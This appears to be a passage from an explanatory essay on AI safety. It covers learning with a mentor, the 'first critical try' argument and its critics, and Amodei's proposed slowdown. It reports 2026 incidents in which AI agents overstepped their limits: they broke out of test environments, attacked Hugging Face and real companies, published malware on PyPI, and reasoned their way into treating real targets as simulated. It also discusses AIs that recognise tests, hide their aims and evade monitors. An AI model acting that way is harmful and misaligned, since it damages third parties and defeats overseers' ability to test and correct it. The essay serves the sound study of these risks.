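Even with this assumption, they prove that safety is impossible in general unless the agent keeps asking. Suppose each patient has one measurement between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 narrow bands. In each band, one dose is perfectly safe and the other has up to a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Knowing the safe dose in one band reveals nothing about the others. An agent that treats a million patients and asks about only 1,000 of them has to guess in at least 9,000 bands. About half its guesses will be wrong, so it will have about a 1 in 77,000 chance of never causing a catastrophe, whereas the mentor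 would certainly have avoided one.

Their main theorem covers cases where the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn if no mistake were fatal. The agent has to know in advance what kinds of pattern are possible. Under some further conditions on how situations arise, the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as *T* grows.

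The algorithm that achieves this keeps a list of candidate rules for what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor at random moments and gives less weight to rules that predicted the wrong answer. It also asks before taking an action if the situation is too different from every one in which the mentor chose that action. The random questions limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each disagreement can be.

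### What the help costs

If *n* numbers describe each situation, the theorem limits total regret to about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions to about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. These simplified formulas give a rough idea of how the limits change over a million decisions.

| Numbers describing each situation | Limit on the added risk of catastrophe | Limit on the questions to the mentor |
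|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 100,000 |
| **2** | 6% | 250,000 |
| **10** | 52% | 720,000 |

In the first row, the agent disagrees with the mentor about 100 times, and each disagreement adds about a 1 in 10,000 risk. If ten numbers described each situation, the agent would have to make about 10⁴² decisions before the formula guaranteed that it asks the mentor about no more than a tenth of them. Doctors use far more than ten facts about a patient. These are upper limits for one algorithm, so a better algorithm, or less hostile situations, might require much less help.

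The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because it ensures only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the person it asks. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding applications where no mentor is almost always safe. A mentor who answers 100,000 questions may also stop paying attention, as people in Anthropic's approval study seemed to do after far fewer.

An attacker could exploit the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions by finding two situations that look alike to the agent but need opposite responses. If an AI system becomes more capable than every available mentor, its mentor will have to judge actions they don't understand.

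### The argument for one critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity will face this problem, with no chance to learn from a failure. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, developed the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument can be set out in five premises.

1. Someone will eventually build an AI that could overpower humanity if it tried.
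2. If such an AI has harmful aims and succeeds, nobody will be left who can correct it.
3. Until then, developers can observe failures only in AIs that couldn't have succeeded.
4. So much changes between those AIs and the first one that could succeed that methods which worked before may well fail.
5. People rarely get something so new and difficult right if they can't repair it afterwards.

If all five are true, developers have to get the first such AI right without having tested their methods on one, and they will probably fail. The name "first critical try" is slightly misleading, because the second and third AIs with this ability mustn't fail either.

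The second premise describes an unrecoverable failure for the whole of society, and few people in the debate dispute it. The third is true almost by definition, because an AI that lacks either access to the outside world or the intelligence to exploit it can't show what it would do with both.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. An AI that could win may be more intelligent than the people checking it, have options it never had in training, and have been designed in large part by an earlier AI. If it has harmful aims and understands its position, it also has a reason to behave well until it can win. For example, if ten important things change and a safety method has an independent 90% chance of surviving each change, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

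To support the fifth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with space probes, among other things. Engineers can test every part of a probe on the ground, but they can't reproduce all the conditions of space or send a mechanic after the launch. Experienced teams have lost probes to mistakes that would have been easy to fix on Earth. Unlike a probe, an AI might try to pass its tests, which could make the results less reliable.

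Even if there is only one critical try, developers may still be able to learn from experiments. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that developers can't learn about alignment from earlier failures. Most of the disagreement is about how much developers can learn from those failures.

### Gradual progress, early warnings and realistic tests

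Critics of the argument expect AI to improve gradually, so the ten changes in the example won't all arrive together. AIs will probably become better than their overseers at programming before they can deceive them reliably, and both may happen well before an AI could defeat every government. Developers could then repair the methods that fail after each change, rather than having to get through all ten at once, provided each failure is survivable and becomes visible before the next change arrives.

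Gradual progress would also produce warnings. Between an AI with no chance of taking over and one certain to succeed, there should be some with a small chance. If many AIs have harmful aims, a few may try too early or clumsily, and developers could then study them. But these warnings would come only if some AIs act despite poor odds. A patient AI would wait, and training away the clumsy attempts might leave only AIs that are better at waiting.

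The critics' third reply is that every test differs from the real case, so pointing out a difference isn't enough to dismiss a test. Car makers crash a few cars and trust the result for thousands of others, because the differences don't matter. Developers could similarly give an AI a fake opportunity to steal its own weights or disable its monitoring, and see whether it takes it. Defenders of the one-try argument answer that an AI, unlike a car, may be able to recognise a test. An AI that would take a real opportunity will then pass up the fake one, because being caught would stop it from achieving its goals.

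This difference matters much less if the AI isn't working against its developers. An honest but imperfect AI may still fail in new situations, but it won't choose the moment when failure does the most damage. Many critics therefore want developers to establish that their AIs aren't adversarial while the AIs are still too weak to defeat them. Developers can also use several monitors, since one that works may be enough to stop an attack. This helps less if the monitors tend to miss the same attacks.

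The two sides therefore disagree mainly about four questions of fact.

| Question | Supporters of the one-try argument | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| **How do the important changes arrive?** | Many at once, or too fast to study | Mostly one at a time |
| **Do weaker AIs reveal the dangerous flaws?** | Some, but not those that appear or pay off only when an AI can win | Usually, often in milder forms |
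| **Can a test pass for a real opportunity?** | Not for an AI cleverer than the testers | Closely enough, especially for weaker AIs |
| **Will developers use the warnings well?** | No, because they are racing and will patch the symptoms | They can, if they have enough time |

The first three are partly questions about AIs that nobody has built yet. But failures at several companies in 2026 provide some early evidence.

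### Four break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

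Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers, and had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the models were connected to the internet because of a mistake in setting up the tests.

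In one incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model recognised that the company was real and carried on.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it first tried to get money for a phone number to register one. When that failed, it found a free email service. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details it collected there to get into more of the company's systems.

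In the third incident, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The incidents were serious, but the organisations could recover by replacing the stolen passwords and repairing their systems. PyPI's own security system removed the malicious program. Recovery may not be complete for everyone affected, because Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records that can be restored only if someone has a copy.

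### What the incidents say about the disagreement

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour by the models, since it had told them that nothing they could reach was real. In September, after a closer investigation, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued their task recklessly.

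The main evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the middle of the incidents. When Anthropic edited the records to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. The experimental model that had stopped by itself continued its attack in most reruns, so its original stop was lucky.

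Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too, so a faulty internet setting doesn't explain all of them.

Much of this supports the critics of the one-try argument. The flaws appeared in models that were far too weak to do irreparable damage, and the models didn't try to hide what they had done, so Anthropic could study the flaws, build tests for them and measure its progress. In a simulation of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors would have reliably blocked such behaviour.

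But the incidents also show that warnings can come late or remain ambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. And Anthropic removed some symptoms of the biased reasoning but found no single cause, so it can't be sure that it fixed the underlying problem.

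The improvement from 80% to 30% is also hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. They might stop if the target were real, or they might persuade themselves that it wasn't, as Mythos 5 had done. No simulation can settle this completely, as supporters of the one-try argument would expect. But here the models behaved worse in reality because they mistook it for a simulation, whereas the argument is about an AI that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

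None of the Claude models in these incidents pursued goals beyond its task or coordinated with others, and none had an opportunity to take over anything important. The incidents are good evidence that today's models can fail in ways testers don't anticipate, and that developers can learn from such failures. They are much weaker evidence of how an AI would behave if it were hiding its aims and could succeed in taking over.

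Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack on Hugging Face caused little economic damage, but that a group of agents with the same flaws and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. If so, developers would have less than a year between the Hugging Face attack and a much more serious one.

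### Buying time to correct mistakes

Developers have less and less time to correct mistakes because AI now helps build its successors. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a flaw takes three months to find, the models will have progressed nearly twice as far in that time as they would have without AI's help.

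*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced AI. As part of the limit on self-improvement, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

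A waiting period before a new model works on its successor can be read as a way to give developers time to correct mistakes. Suppose a new model has a flaw that its developers need 50 days to find. Without a wait, the model spends those 50 days writing code and training data for its successor, and the developers then have to check all of that work for the effects of the flaw. With a 60-day wait, they find the flaw before the model starts that work. With a 14-day wait, the model still works on its successor for 36 days before they find it.

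Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now, as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used some of the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

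Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model of AI development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". The result depends on one forecasting model, and Amodei's other measures could add to the delay.

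Critics who accept the one-try argument, or a similar one, think Amodei's proposed slowdown is far too small. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the proposal a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

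Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because it would postpone AI's benefits, including medical treatments, and might let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. He also believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, though not zero. Like the one-try argument, the case for a pause depends partly on whether weaker models reveal most of the dangerous flaws. If they do, a few extra months to study those models could be very valuable, but otherwise the delay would mostly postpone the critical try.

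A wait also helps more if someone is looking for mistakes. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July had happened in April, and the fourth went unnoticed from January to August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. If a 60-day wait had begun with the earliest of these incidents, it would have ended before anyone knew of a problem. But once Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified three incidents by the next.

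A search like that can find break-ins because they leave traces. An AI that behaved perfectly until it could win would leave no traces, however long researchers waited, so they would have to use that time to find better ways to examine what happens inside it.
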